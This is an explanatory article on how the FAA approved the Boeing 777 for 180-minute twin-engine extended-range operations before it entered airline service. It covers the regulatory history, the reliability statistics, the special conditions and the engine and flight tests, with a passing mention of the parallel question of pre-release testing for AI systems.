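# How the Boeing 777 won 180-minute ETOPS approval before entering service, and whether testing can replace a track record

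## Why did a new twin-engine airliner normally wait years for 180-minute approval?

In May 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180-minute ETOPS, a month before United Airlines first carried passengers on the wide-body, long-range twin. ETOPS, short for "extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes", covers the rules for flying a twin-engine airliner more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. The approval let United plan routes on which the nearest suitable airport was up to three hours away on one engine. Earlier twins had needed about two years of airline flying to get 180-minute approval. For the 777, the FAA relied instead on how Boeing had designed and tested it.

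People now also debate whether testing before release can replace a track record for AI systems, so the case has some interest outside aviation. Judging the case requires knowing what the two years were for.

### The 60-minute rule

In 1936, US regulators began requiring an airline that wanted a route to show that it had landing fields at least every 100 miles. In 1953 they replaced this rule with a time limit. An airplane with fewer than four engines could not fly a route that took it more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured in still air at the speed it could hold with one engine stopped. A suitable airport has the runway and services the airplane needs, and weather fit for landing at the time.

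The limit reflected how often engines failed at the time, as DeSantis (2013) recounts in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*. In 1952 a piston engine failed about once in 4,000 hours, and an airplane lost two engines about once in 8 million flight hours. An airline industry with 200 such airplanes, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect a double failure every 16 years.

Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and they did not become less reliable as they grew more powerful. In 1964 the FAA released three-engine jets from the 60-minute rule. The rule still applied to twins, but few of them could fly far enough for it to matter. The FAA's Administrator could also grant exceptions, and in 1977 Eastern Airlines got 75 minutes for its flights to the Caribbean, where airports are plentiful and the weather is mostly mild. Then Boeing developed the 767, a twin that could cross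 an ocean, and in 1980 it asked the FAA to reconsider the rule.

### What the remaining engine has to do

The obvious fear is that after one engine fails, the other will too. Dick Taylor, the Boeing vice president who argued for long twin-engine flights, answered that a third or fourth engine helps only when two engines fail for unrelated reasons, which had become extremely unlikely. A shared cause can stop any number of engines. He had a recent example in the Air Canada 767 that took off in July 1983 with half the fuel it needed, after a mistake in converting units. It lost both engines, as it would have lost four, and glided to a former air base.

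Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA, had told Taylor it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed such flights. By 1983 he said he worried less about engine reliability than about icing. An airplane that loses an engine has to fly lower, and Helms pictured it stuck between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, where icing is worst. The remaining engine must then keep the airplane flying, supply its electricity and hydraulic pressure, and divert some of its hot air to keep ice off, possibly for hours.

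Fire is a separate hazard. A cargo hold's suppression system can control a fire only for a fixed time, so an airplane that flies farther from an airport has to carry more suppressant.

The FAA addressed both worries in *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), its first general guidance on these flights. It warned that failures in other systems could be a bigger problem than engine failures. It asked for at least three independent sources of alternating current, and for enough cargo-fire protection to last the longest diversion (an unplanned landing at an airport other than the destination) plus 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing. Boeing had meanwhile fitted the 767 with a fourth generator, driven by a hydraulic motor. The other three ran off the two engines and the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail. Helms, who left in January 1984, had reportedly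 changed his mind by then because of the extra power and fire protection.

ETOPS limits are in minutes of flight in still air, which is a weakness. According to a 1987 Massachusetts Institute of Technology report commissioned by the FAA, a strong headwind could lengthen the flight to the diversion airport by 20% or more, while engineers had designed the fire suppression to last little more than the nominal time.

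### Advisory Circular 120-42A

The 1985 guidance allowed at most 120 minutes, or 138 for airlines that met extra conditions. On December 30, 1988, the FAA replaced it with Advisory Circular 120-42A, which added the 180-minute level and was in force while Boeing designed the 777. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to satisfy a rule, but not the only way. According to the FAA's summary in the Federal Register (2003), an airplane normally became eligible for 120 minutes once the world fleet had flown reliably for at least 250,000 engine hours, and for 180 minutes after at least a year of reliable flying at 120. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns also could be no higher than 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes, and 0.02 for 180.

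Engine hours count each engine separately, so a ten-hour flight by a twin adds 20. A shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours means one shutdown in 50,000 engine hours, or 25,000 hours of flying for a twin. A twin that flies 4,000 hours a year would have an in-flight shutdown about once every six years. At a rate of 0.05, it would have one about every two and a half years. A shutdown need not be an accident, since every airliner must be able to fly on safely after losing an engine. A crew may also stop an engine as a precaution, such as after an oil warning.

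After one engine stops, the danger is that the other stops before the airplane lands. If each engine stops at a rate of r per hour, one of a twin's two engines stops at a rate of 2r, and the other then stops during a diversion of T hours with a probability of about rT. The chance of losing both engines is therefore about 2r²T per flight hour.

| Engine and diversion time | One shutdown in | Both engines lost to unrelated causes |
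|---|---|---|
| Piston engine of 1952, 60 minutes | 4,000 engine hours | once in 8 million flight hours |
| Jet at 0.05 per 1,000 hours, 120 minutes | 20,000 engine hours | once in 100 million flight hours |
| Jet at 0.02 per 1,000 hours, 180 minutes | 50,000 engine hours | once in about 420 million flight hours |

The piston result matches the figure DeSantis gives. The 120-minute result exactly matches the target the FAA set in 1985, which was a probability of no more than one in 100 million per hour of losing both engines to independent causes. A ceiling of about 0.04 would have met the same target at 180 minutes, but the FAA required half that.

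The formula is crude. It overstates the risk by treating every shutdown as if it happened at the farthest point of the route. Shutdowns are rarest in cruise, and the rate during take-off is 6 to 16 times the fleet average, according to data in the Federal Register. In other ways the formula understates the risk, because it leaves out causes that can stop both engines, such as empty tanks or the same maintenance error on each, and any extra strain on the engine still running.

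Rates this low are also hard to measure, which helps explain the 250,000 hours. Suppose an engine's true rate is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, too high for 180 minutes. In 25,000 engine hours it would have 1.25 shutdowns on average, and more than a quarter of the time it would have none. In 250,000 hours it would have about 12, compared with five for an engine with a rate of 0.02, so the two would rarely be confused. Thirty twins each flying 4,200 hours a year would take a year to accumulate that many engine hours.

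The FAA considered individual failures as well as statistics. Under its 1985 guidance, specialists reviewed each significant failure and wanted a verified fix for it. Many of those failures came to light in airline service. DeSantis counted 25 reported events on about 13,000 ETOPS flights between May 1985 and December 1986. Twenty-one of the 25 flights turned back or diverted, though only six of the events happened more than 60 minutes from an airport. In three cases, crews had to shut down an engine because maintenance mistakes had left it short of oil. In one of the three, mechanics had not tightened a gearbox accessory.

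In the early 1980s, engine makers did not put much effort into achieving low shutdown rates during development. They expected an engine to "mature" as they corrected the problems airlines ran into. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994), a set of requirements written for the 777 alone, states that experience had generally shown that it took a period of passenger service to find and resolve problems that normal certification had missed.

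The FAA normally required 250,000 hours, but it said in 1985 that it could accept fewer if "adequate compensating factors", such as long experience with the same engine on a different airplane, gave a reasonably equivalent body of data.

### Approving the airplane and approving the airline

An engine can fail because of its design or because a mechanic left a gearbox fitting loose, so the FAA makes two separate findings. Type design approval is the finding that a combination of airplane and engine is fit for ETOPS. Operational approval is the finding that a given airline may fly ETOPS routes with it. The 1985 guidance's standard flight manual wording for an approved airplane warned that the type design finding "does not constitute approval to conduct extended range operations".

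To get operational approval for 120 minutes, an airline normally needed 12 consecutive months of experience with that airplane and engine. The FAA reviewed the airline's maintenance, crew training and own engine shutdown record. It then watched a validation flight on which the crew had to cope with emergencies such as the loss of an engine, unless the airline had already shown this in a simulation, and afterward amended the airline's operating permissions. Approval for 180 minutes required a further year of flying at 120. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), a guide for airlines, charts the two steps at roughly 12 months each, which add up to the usual "two years".

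An airline that already had the experience could get approval much faster. American Airlines received the first 180-minute operational approval by April 1989, little more than three months after the new circular, because it had been flying 767s across the Atlantic for some time. Its 767-200s had a shutdown rate of 0.019 per 1,000 engine hours that year, just inside the limit.

Accounts of the 777 often merge type-design approval with operational approval. DeSantis writes that if Boeing met the special conditions, both would come together. The FAA states that the special conditions covered only type design, and that each airline still had to apply for operational approval under the circular. The FAA wrote the conditions, so its reading takes precedence. Both approvals came in May 1995, which probably explains the confusion.

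### What the wait would have cost Boeing

In the early 1990s airlines were looking to replace their older 747s, DC-10s and L-1011s. McDonnell Douglas offered the three-engine MD-11, which entered service at the end of 1990, and Airbus offered the four-engine A340. Boeing was the last of the three manufacturers to launch its aircraft, the twin-engine 777, in October 1990.

Two engines burn less fuel and need less maintenance than three or four. On the first ETOPS passenger flight, from Boston to Paris in February 1985, a TWA 767 used about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, some 7,000 less than the three-engine L-1011 that usually flew the route. The L-1011 was a bigger airplane, which accounts for some of the difference. Boeing wanted that kind of saving in an airplane the size of an L-1011 or larger, with the range to cross oceans. The FAA put the 777's range at 6,600 nautical miles with three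 classes of seats.

Under the circular, an airline that bought the 777 would have had to wait two years to use its long range. In its first year the airplane would have flown mostly domestic routes. In its second it could have crossed the North Atlantic at 120 minutes, but it could not have flown from the US mainland to Hawaii, which requires more than 150 minutes. The airline could instead have chosen the MD-11 or the A340, which were not subject to the 60-minute rule and could cross the Pacific on the day of delivery.

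Pratt & Whitney had already lost a sale because of this wait. *Aviation Week* reported in March 1988, more than two years before Boeing launched the 777, that the Australian airline Qantas had chosen General Electric's CF6-80C2 engine over Pratt & Whitney's PW4000. Qantas needed to start ETOPS flights as soon as possible, and the PW4000 was about a year short of the hours it needed to qualify. The lesson applied directly to the 777, because the first 777s would use PW4000-series engines.

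In 1988 Boeing began an internal study of what might replace service experience. On July 6, 1989, Phil Condit, one of its senior executives, made it policy that any new or derivative Boeing twin would support 180-minute ETOPS from its entry into service. Boeing employees called this "early ETOPS" or "ETOPS out-of-the-box". Boeing applied for the 777's type certificate on June 18, 1990. Anthony Broderick, the FAA associate administrator who dealt with the proposal, was open to the idea but said that in 1990 he would not have signed a contract to buy or sell an airplane that depended on it. The FAA had no procedure for approving a twin for ETOPS before any airline had flown it, and did not finish writing one until 1994. Europe's regulators, acting jointly as the Joint Aviation Authorities, chose to keep part of the wait.

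## What did the FAA accept in place of airline service?

The FAA accepted a set of obligations covering how Boeing designed and tested the 777 and how it monitored the airplane in airline service. The FAA published these on June 1, 1994, as Special Conditions 25-ANM-84. They had five "elements", which the FAA believed together made up for the missing service experience. Boeing and the FAA took about five years to reach this point.

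### How the special conditions came about

After setting its policy in 1989, Boeing still had to persuade the FAA. Late that year it held a symposium on early ETOPS at the Museum of Flight in Seattle, followed by another in May 1990. At the 1989 meeting, the FAA's Broderick was open to the idea but pointed out that airline flying had also given the agency confidence in an airline's maintenance, dispatch and crew training. DeSantis quotes him as saying that nobody could eliminate that phase "without thought, preparation, and analysis".

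Two engine makers sought early ETOPS approval before Boeing did, and the FAA had considered their proposals by January 1990. One proposal was for an engine of 35,000 to 40,000 pounds of thrust, about half the thrust of the first 777 engines. It failed because the engine "simply did not live up to expectations". The other company's engine also fell short despite a "very low initial shutdown rate", so a good early record was apparently not enough for approval.

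By April 1991 the FAA considered early ETOPS a "viable concept", and it gave Boeing, Pratt & Whitney and United draft criteria to review. Boeing responded late that year with a three-volume proposal. Pilots were wary. Bob Reich, a United first officer on the Air Line Pilots Association committee following the issue, called the idea "a pure marketing ploy". A few weeks later he wrote in the *Seattle Times* that it remained to be seen whether Boeing would succeed, but the attempt would make the 777 a far better product.

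The FAA thought Boeing's plan was feasible because several recent combinations of airplane and engine had been reliable enough for ETOPS from their first day in service. The FAA's main example was the Airbus A320, although Airbus itself opposed early ETOPS.

The FAA published its formal proposal on May 5, 1993, and seven commenters replied. Two of them opposed 180-minute approval before the airplane had flown in airline service. One would have allowed 120 minutes at first, then 180 minutes after 20,000 engine hours for an engine derived from an existing one or 50,000 for a new one. The FAA did not name this commenter, but the Joint Aviation Authorities in Europe settled on the same figures, requiring 20,000 hours for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines and 50,000 for General Electric's GE90.

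The FAA kept to 180 minutes from the start. Its special conditions took effect on July 1, 1994, eleven months before the 777 won its approval, so Boeing must have designed much of the airplane to drafts of them. Boeing had begun testing in a new $370 million systems laboratory in late 1992.

US rules let the FAA write special conditions when an airplane has a "novel or unusual" design feature that the general rules do not cover. For the 777, the FAA treated the method of approval as the novel feature, because the airplane would be found fit for ETOPS when it received its type certificate, the FAA's basic approval of a design. The advisory circular had left room for other ways to satisfy the rule, but the special conditions were binding because they became part of the 777's certification basis, the list of rules its design had to meet. Boeing had to meet every special condition to skip the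 service experience.

| Element | Paragraph | What Boeing had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Design for reliability | (c)(1) | The design prevents failures that would stop an engine |
| Lessons learned | (c)(2) | Problems that caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier airplanes will not recur |
| Test requirements | (c)(4) and (e) | The fixes work, and the engines and airplane hold up over many simulated flights |
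| Demonstrated reliability | (h)(1) | The test airplanes have the same kinds of failures, about as often, as airplanes with 180-minute approval |
| Problem tracking | (f) | Problems that could affect ETOPS safety reach the FAA promptly and get a proven fix, before and after approval |

### Designing to prevent shutdowns

Until then, the FAA's design rules had required only that an airplane survive an engine shutdown. Under section 25.901 of the regulations, no single propulsion failure, and no probable combination of failures, could jeopardize continued safe flight and landing. Engineers call this "fail-safe" design. An oil fitting that might work loose and force the crew to shut down an engine could be acceptable, since the airplane could land on the other engine. The FAA acknowledged that, as a result, preventing shutdowns had not been a major objective in earlier designs.

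Paragraph (c)(1) changed this. Boeing had to design the propulsion system to "preclude failures or malfunctions that could result in an engine inflight shutdown". No design can fully achieve this, since any engine can fail. In practice, an engineer choosing a seal or a sensor had to consider whether its failure could stop the engine, even if the airplane would land safely afterward. The FAA expected the requirement to have an "enormous effect" on reliability, and said it was the only design standard it had to add to the existing rules.

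Boeing set a numerical "budget" for engine shutdowns and required that no component contribute more than its share. If the budget were one shutdown in 50,000 hours, the maximum rate allowed for 180-minute ETOPS, and 20 components shared it equally, each could cause only one shutdown in a million hours.

One commenter thought the FAA should also carry over specific design criteria from its circular, such as the ability to cruise on one engine at 22,000 feet, just above the icing altitudes that had worried Helms, and a list of the electrical services that backup power must supply. The FAA declined because it had written those criteria for airplanes designed without considering ETOPS, and it thought fixed numbers might prove inappropriate if the 777's design changed. Paragraph (c)(3) instead required Boeing to explain what it had done in seven areas, including fuel supply, navigation, single-engine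 altitude, and cockpit displays whose failure would not cause a needless diversion. The FAA did accept a suggestion that Boeing consider alerts for abnormal fuel transfers between tanks.

This left Boeing freer to choose its own solutions and made approval depend more on the FAA's judgment of them. For the electrical system, for example, the FAA's 1985 guidance had called for at least three independent sources of alternating current. On the 777, each engine drove a main generator and a backup generator, and the auxiliary power unit drove another. If all of those failed, a small turbine would drop into the airstream and power a standby generator for as long as the airplane kept flying. With one engine stopped, the crew would still have the other engine's two generators, the auxiliary power unit's generator, and the turbine in reserve.

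Under paragraph (d)(1), Boeing's failure analyses had to assume a diversion of three hours on one engine, followed by 15 minutes of holding near the diversion airport, and to account for the crew's workload over that time. Boeing also had to provide a monitoring procedure that would show an airline when an engine had worn too much to deliver the thrust needed for a single-engine diversion, though the FAA did not expect the procedure to predict failures.

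Maintenance mistakes had caused engine shutdowns on early ETOPS flights, and better engine design can prevent only some of them. Boeing therefore had to set up one program to find and correct errors in maintenance and flight operations, and another to limit manufacturing problems, partly through early checks of factory tooling.

### Using the record of earlier airplanes

Because the 777 had no service record, paragraph (c)(2) required Boeing to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems that had occurred on its earlier airplanes in each system important to ETOPS. The review covered parts from outside suppliers and, as far as possible, components on other manufacturers' aircraft. For each relevant problem, Boeing had to name the specific action that would prevent it on the 777.

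The FAA's one example was a design practice that prevents mechanics from cross-connecting connectors. If two adjacent connectors fit each other's sockets, someone will eventually swap them, so a designer can give each a shape that fits only its own socket. The FAA did not name an airplane on which such a swap had caused trouble. Its point was that some lessons apply to any system, even one with new technology.

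Many known causes of shutdowns were just as mundane. Pratt & Whitney had urged airlines to inspect engines for frayed wires, missing clamps and loose nuts, all of which had caused shutdowns on ETOPS airplanes, according to DeSantis. Boeing could address a problem by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the maintenance manual, or by removing the part that caused it.

The FAA reasoned that if Boeing removed the known causes of engine shutdowns, the airplane would have some margin for unforeseen ones. If the limit is one shutdown in 50,000 hours, an engine without the old problems can have more unexpected shutdowns and still meet it. The FAA did not claim that Boeing's work would eliminate every cause.

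A commenter objected that the method gets weaker as the new design departs from the old. The commenter said there was "substantial evidence" that the review "ceases to be fully effective" past a certain level of difference, and that new technology has no history to review. The commenter wanted the FAA to state how much service experience a completely new design would need.

The FAA agreed that past experience may not be relevant beyond a certain point, but it set no figure. It said that a manufacturer can still learn from how it introduced other new technology, for example by changing its quality control, and that paragraph (e)(4) separately required tests of any technology new to Boeing. It also refused to treat new and derivative engines differently, arguing that the industry had never agreed on how to tell them apart and that in a sense every engine since the first turbines derives from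 earlier ones.

That is a fair point about definitions, but it does not fully answer the objection. An engine that shares most of its parts with one already in service has a more useful history than one that shares few. The European authorities were willing to make that distinction, and they judged that the GE90 had too little in common with earlier engines.

### What the tests had to show

Paragraph (c)(4) required Boeing to define tests that would prove it had fixed the past problems identified in its review. Its engineers could run many of these tests early, on a bench with prototype parts. The larger tests in paragraph (e) had to use the configuration Boeing intended to certify, with enough of the surrounding hardware and software to reproduce the real installation.

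In the main tests, one engine of each type, in a complete nacelle (the housing around an engine), had to run for 3,000 cycles, each equivalent to one flight. An auxiliary power unit had to do the same. The FAA picked 3,000 cycles because nearly all the problems that had caused shutdowns on ETOPS airplanes had occurred within that many cycles. For each engine type, a complete airplane then had to make at least 1,000 flights that simulated airline operations, at least 500 of them with an engine that had already been through thousands of cycles. There was also a vibration test of the whole engine installation, up to where it meets the wing, to look for resonances that could crack a part or a fluid line.

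Boeing had to operate and maintain the test airplane using the manuals that airlines would get. A faulty instruction in a manual can stop an engine, just as a faulty part can, and the FAA wanted to find such errors before an airline's mechanics did.

Paragraph (e)(2) required Boeing to submit its failure analyses, which set out how systems might fail and how likely each failure was, before the tests began. The FAA later had to check whether the failures in testing were consistent with the assumptions in those analyses. Submitting the analyses first would have made it harder for Boeing to quietly revise an assumption to fit a result.

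Under paragraph (h)(1), the FAA judged the results by demonstrated reliability. The type and frequency of failures had to be consistent with what it would expect on airplanes that already had 180-minute approval. The FAA counted only failures of parts that matched the final design. It described this as a comparison "in gross terms", in which the 777s would have the same kinds of problems about as often as airplanes in airline service. It set no numerical limit on the shutdown rate.

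When the FAA amended the special conditions, it explained in the Federal Register (2003) that in practice it expected no significant failures during the long tests. A serious design flaw would be unlikely to show up on a single airplane over 1,000 flights, so if one did, the FAA would take it as a sign that the design was not suitable for ETOPS.

### Tracking problems after approval

Under paragraph (f), Boeing had to run an FAA-approved system for tracking any problem that could affect the safety of ETOPS flights. During development, it had to report each problem promptly and submit its planned correction for FAA review. The FAA would not approve the airplane until proven fixes were in place, and each fix had to eliminate both the specific fault and any similar fault elsewhere in the design. The FAA called this a "fix all problems" approach and had also used it for earlier ETOPS approvals.

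The length of the obligation was new. Boeing had to keep the system running for at least the first 250,000 engine hours of airline service, and it had to arrange beforehand what data would come from that service and who would supply it. At a minimum, the data had to be sufficient for engineers to identify the specific cause of every incident that manufacturers already had to report, and of any other failure that could prevent a safe landing or make it harder for the crew to cope.

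The circular normally required the same 250,000 hours before an airplane could get even 120-minute approval, so the FAA had in effect moved those hours to after approval. Under the circular, a new twin would accumulate them on routes within an hour of an airport, but the 777 could do so up to three hours from one, with passengers on board. The FAA would learn much the same things about the engines, but a serious flaw could now appear where it was more dangerous.

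Paragraph (f)(5) was partly a response to that risk. For each engine type, the manufacturer had to keep running one engine on the ground so that it stayed ahead of every airline engine in cycles completed. This "lead" engine and its associated equipment had to be representative of production engines. If a part was going to wear out after a certain number of flights, the lead engine should reach that number before any engine on an airliner did.

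A test engine can easily stay ahead of airliners on long routes in cycles, because it can skip most of the cruise. A twin that flies 4,200 hours a year on seven-hour flights makes only 600 flights, so it needs five years to reach 3,000 cycles. But an engine on the ground never spends hours in the extreme cold of high altitude, so a problem that depends on such conditions might appear first on an airliner.

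The program had to run for the same 250,000 hours. The FAA's 1993 proposal did not make the program a condition of approval, but one commenter pointed out that a late start could let the airline engines catch up. The FAA agreed and added paragraph (i)(7), which required the test program to be in place before the 777 could get 180-minute approval.

The FAA also rejected a suggestion that Boeing bring every problem under control within 30 days. It said some problems would need a faster response and others could wait, so its specialists would set a deadline for each. For a serious problem, the FAA could issue an airworthiness directive, which airlines must follow. It could also add a required part or procedure to a document listing the configuration and maintenance a 777 needed for ETOPS. The FAA expected this document to be very short because Boeing planned to build every 777 to ETOPS standards.

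By 2003 the FAA was describing problem tracking as the "catch-all" for design flaws that the rest of the process had missed.

### The Reliability Assessment Board

Under the circular, a panel of FAA specialists had judged the reliability of engines and their associated systems. For the 777, the FAA formed a Reliability Assessment Board, which looked at the whole airplane to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

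All the Board's members came from the FAA, which asked nine of its offices to take part. They included the offices that certify airplanes and engines, the groups in Seattle and Boston that evaluate aircraft from an operator's point of view, and the divisions responsible for airline operations and maintenance. For the Pratt & Whitney version, the FAA also included the office that oversees United Airlines, which could contribute knowledge of the first customer. One commenter feared that engine specialists would dominate and wanted the FAA to name experts in avionics, flight controls and other systems. The FAA thought this unnecessary, since the Board could not make its findings without such experts.

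The Board reviewed the program periodically as it went along. At the end it made a recommendation to the manager of the FAA's Transport Airplane Directorate, who signed the special conditions. Paragraph (g)(2) listed what it had to find:

- Boeing had resolved every source of engine shutdown, thrust loss or other trouble that could seriously affect safety in service.
- Analysis or testing showed that each resolution worked, whether it was a change to the design, the manufacturing, or the operating or maintenance procedures.
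- The resolutions would be in place before the airplane entered service.
- The engine's shutdown history in testing was suitable for the approval Boeing wanted.
- Any interim measures that affected operations were acceptable when added together.
- The failures that occurred were consistent with Boeing's failure analyses.

Some permanent fixes might not be ready until months after the first passenger flights. The Board could let the 777 begin ETOPS flights with temporary solutions, such as extra inspections, as long as their combined effect was not too great.

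The Board's main power came from paragraph (h)(2). If flight testing turned up an unplanned shutdown, a loss of thrust, or a problem that endangered a diversion, and fixing it required a major redesign, the FAA would delay approval or grant a shorter diversion time unless Boeing convinced the Board that the fix worked.

A single shutdown would therefore not end the program if Boeing could explain and fix it. The FAA preferred this to a fixed pass mark on the shutdown rate, because failing a mark would only delay the program, whereas reviewing each problem would get it corrected. But a manufacturer under pressure to deliver will usually offer an explanation and a fix, so the Board had to be able to judge whether a plausible fix would work. It had considerable resources for this. DeSantis reports that the 777's certification took 120,000 hours of FAA officials' time, about three times as much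 as any other airplane's, and that early ETOPS added nine months to the process.

The Board also had to consider the five elements together. "No single element is sufficient by itself", the FAA wrote, but in combination they were "an acceptable substitute for actual airline service experience". A review of past problems covers only those that have already occurred. Tests on a few engines can reveal a flaw, but they cannot measure a shutdown rate as low as the one the FAA wanted. Problem tracking after approval can identify a problem only once something has gone wrong.

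It is harder to show that the five elements were enough together, and the FAA offered no calculation showing that they were. The elements overlap because Boeing based many of its tests on the review of past problems. A kind of failure Boeing had never seen might therefore escape both the review and those tests, leaving the long simulated-flight tests and the tracking to catch it. The FAA had also never approved an airplane this way, so it had no earlier case to check against. The claim that the five were enough was an engineering judgment by people who had spent a decade reviewing ETOPS failures.

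### Approval in May 1995

Boeing had asked for ETOPS approval at the same time as the type certificate, but the Board had not finished its work when the certificate was issued. FAA and JAA officials were still assessing the last test flight data when United took delivery of its first 777, Guy Norris reported at the time. The FAA approved the airplane for ETOPS on May 30, subject to corrective actions listed in the Board's report. According to Boeing (1998), the first time a manufacturer received both approvals on the same day was in May 1998, for the 777-300.

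United still needed its own operational approval, and no airline could have had the year of experience with the airplane that the circular normally called for. The FAA handled this under a separate Operational Approval Plan and wrote in a letter of May 24 that Boeing had met all of the plan's requirements. However, United limited its 777s to 120 minutes for the first few months as a concession to its pilots' union.

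## What were the tests, and what happened in them?

Boeing offered three engines on the 777: Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 series, General Electric's GE90 and Rolls-Royce's Trent 800. The plane had to pass the same tests with each. The special conditions fixed the number of cycles and flights, and Boeing proposed the detailed methods in a plan that the FAA had to approve. The Pratt & Whitney version finished its tests in May 1995, in time for the first passenger flight. The GE90 version was already carrying passengers when it began its 1,000 test flights, and neither it nor the Trent version won 180-minute approval until October 1996.

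### Laboratory, vibration and auxiliary power tests

Boeing could test the 777's systems before it had built the airplane. In a systems laboratory like the one it began using in late 1992, engineers connect real computers, generators and hydraulic parts to a flight simulation, so that each part gets roughly the signals and loads it would get in the air. They can switch off a generator and see whether the others take over, without risking a crew.

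While the first 777 was still under construction, Boeing called the laboratory "literally a test plane that 'flies'" in a text later copied into a pilots' forum thread, *How Boeing lost their way*. In the same text, Boeing promised more than 70 new tests for the engines and more than 140 for the systems, but these publicity figures don't show how many faults the tests found.

Some failures still had to be tested in flight. On February 2, 1995, a 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines was descending quickly from 43,000 feet on battery power alone during a certification test when a clamp on an air-conditioning duct failed and the cabin lost pressure. Norris reported that the crew made an emergency landing at Boeing Field in Seattle and that four flight-test engineers went to hospital for observation. The flight was not one of the 1,000 for ETOPS, but a loss of cabin pressure far from land is an emergency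 that ETOPS planning has to cover. Similarly minor faults, loose nuts and missing clamps, had stopped engines on earlier twins.

The vibration tests targeted parts like these. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so every engine shakes a little, and the shaking does the most harm when its frequency matches the natural frequency of a pipe or bracket. Each part attached to an engine changes the natural frequencies of the assembly, so engineers had to test the whole installation together.

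George Pirtle, who managed the GE90's integration with the airplane, described GE's method in GE Aircraft Engines' company magazine, *The Leading Edge* (1992). GE would fit an engine with instruments to measure its vibration, and would also run "stairstep" endurance tests, which hold an engine at one speed after another, with the rotor badly out of balance. It scheduled these tests very early to leave time to redesign whatever broke. It expected trouble mostly in the "externals", such as the pipes and accessories on the outside of the engine.

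The auxiliary power unit had to complete 3,000 cycles of its own. Crews use it mainly on the ground, but if an engine fails over the ocean, it may have to start after hours in extreme cold. The FAA required this test only if a manufacturer wanted to count the unit as a backup source of electricity, which Boeing did.

### 3,000 cycles on a test stand

Before GE designed its test program, it and Boeing examined why GE engines on Boeing airplanes had shut down in their early service. They concluded that engine makers needed to test "everything below the wing" as one unit and develop the maintenance instructions along with the engine. The FAA's requirement for a complete nacelle followed the same logic, since a bare engine on a stand lacks much of the plumbing and wiring whose failure can shut down an engine on an airplane.

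The 3,000-cycle run came late in a much longer program. Before certification, GE planned 6,000 hours of testing on complete propulsion systems, with five development engines fitted with all the equipment they would have on the airplane. It also planned 17,400 cycles to look for fatigue, the cracking that repeated heavy loads cause in metal, and 4,850 cycles with long cruises. Flight International reported that GE90 engines had run more than 13,500 endurance cycles by July 1995.

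For the ETOPS run itself, GE set aside an early production engine, complete with nacelle and the Boeing strut that would attach it to the wing. The plan had three parts:

- The engine would run its 3,000 cycles out of balance, to match the roughest engine that could pass inspection at the factory.
- It would simulate 180-minute diversions, supplying as much electricity and compressed air as a lone engine would have to.
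- Staff from GE, Boeing and British Airways would maintain it by the book. They would take the engine off the stand and put it back as if changing it on a wing, replace the low-pressure turbine, and swap every part that an airline's mechanics would normally replace at the airport.

The maintenance work tested the manuals and tools as much as the engine. Mechanics had to keep to the published time for each job, because a procedure that is safe when a specialist takes all day may be less safe when an airline crew has two hours.

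Pratt & Whitney tested its PW4084 in much the same way at West Palm Beach, Florida. The company had hoped to finish in November 1994, but a minor failure interrupted the run at around 700 cycles, and the engine completed its 3,000th cycle on January 28, 1995. The engine ran at twice the vibration expected in normal service, and the test included three simulated diversions, each with three hours at maximum continuous thrust, the highest thrust an engine may hold without a time limit. Aviation Week's *PW4084 Endurance Test Includes Three ETOPS Simulations* confirms the three diversions but calls the run a "3,000-hour" test, probably a mistake for 3,000 cycles.

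After a run like this, the engine maker does a teardown inspection, taking the engine apart to examine every part. The FAA wrote in 1994 that a complete teardown was planned for every engine in the 3,000-cycle test, and that the Reliability Assessment Board needed the results. The special conditions did not require a teardown, but all three engine makers did one, each deciding for itself what counted as an adequate inspection, according to the FAA's later review in the Federal Register.

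### How many years are 3,000 cycles?

Accounts of these runs often convert the cycles into years of airline service, but the conversions differ. Norris equated Pratt & Whitney's 3,000 cycles with about six years. Flight International described the same number on Rolls-Royce's Trent as "almost four years". GE expected its run to simulate two years.

The tests were the same length, but the three accounts evidently assumed flights of different lengths, though none states its assumption. For an airliner that flies 4,200 hours a year, it works out as follows.

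| Account | 3,000 cycles equal | Flights a year | Average flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Aircraft Engines, on the GE90 | 2 years | 1,500 | 2.8 hours |
| Flight International, on the Trent 800 | almost 4 years | about 750 | about 5.6 hours |
| Norris, on the PW4084 | about 6 years | 500 | 8.4 hours |

The 3,000 cycles represent six years of service for an airplane that mostly crosses oceans, or two years for one on domestic routes. The six-year figure seems more relevant to ETOPS because the 777 was meant for long ocean flights, but it also makes the testing look more extensive. GE was inconsistent too, since it described the 1,000 flights as one year of service, and at that rate 3,000 cycles would be three years.

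GE's figure of two years may have come from the wait for 180-minute approval that the test was meant to replace. The FAA said the 3,000-cycle engine represented the most heavily used engine an airline would have had by the time a twin-engine plane earned that approval in the usual way.

The test stand left out most of the cruising, so the engines ran for less time than these figures suggest. Six years at 4,200 hours a year, for example, would be 25,200 hours, or nearly three years of nonstop running. Cycles are therefore the safer unit for comparing the tests.

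### What the 1,000 flights were for

Ground runs don't reproduce the effects of altitude, so the FAA wanted a well-used engine on the airplane for at least half of the 1,000 flights.

The FAA asked for so many flights because most shutdowns happen early in a flight. The shutdown rate is 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during the climb and even higher during take-off. Parts that fail under high thrust are most likely to fail in these phases. A poorly fitted oil pipe tends to leak soon after departure, and each landing gives mechanics another chance to make a mistake. An airplane that makes 1,000 short flights is therefore exposed to more of the usual causes of shutdowns than one that spends the same hours on long flights.

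When the FAA proposed the rule about the well-used engine, one commenter objected that engineers would learn more by taking such an engine apart and inspecting it, since new problems tend to appear in young engines rather than old ones. The commenter also worried that flying the engine would rule out a complete teardown. The FAA answered that time at altitude would show whether the ground-test results held in the air. To protect the teardown, it allowed manufacturers to fly "another suitable high-cycle engine" instead of the one from the 3,000-cycle run. Before the used engine went on the airplane, it had to pass an inspection against the limits in the maintenance manual, and any problem found in that inspection went into the tracking system.

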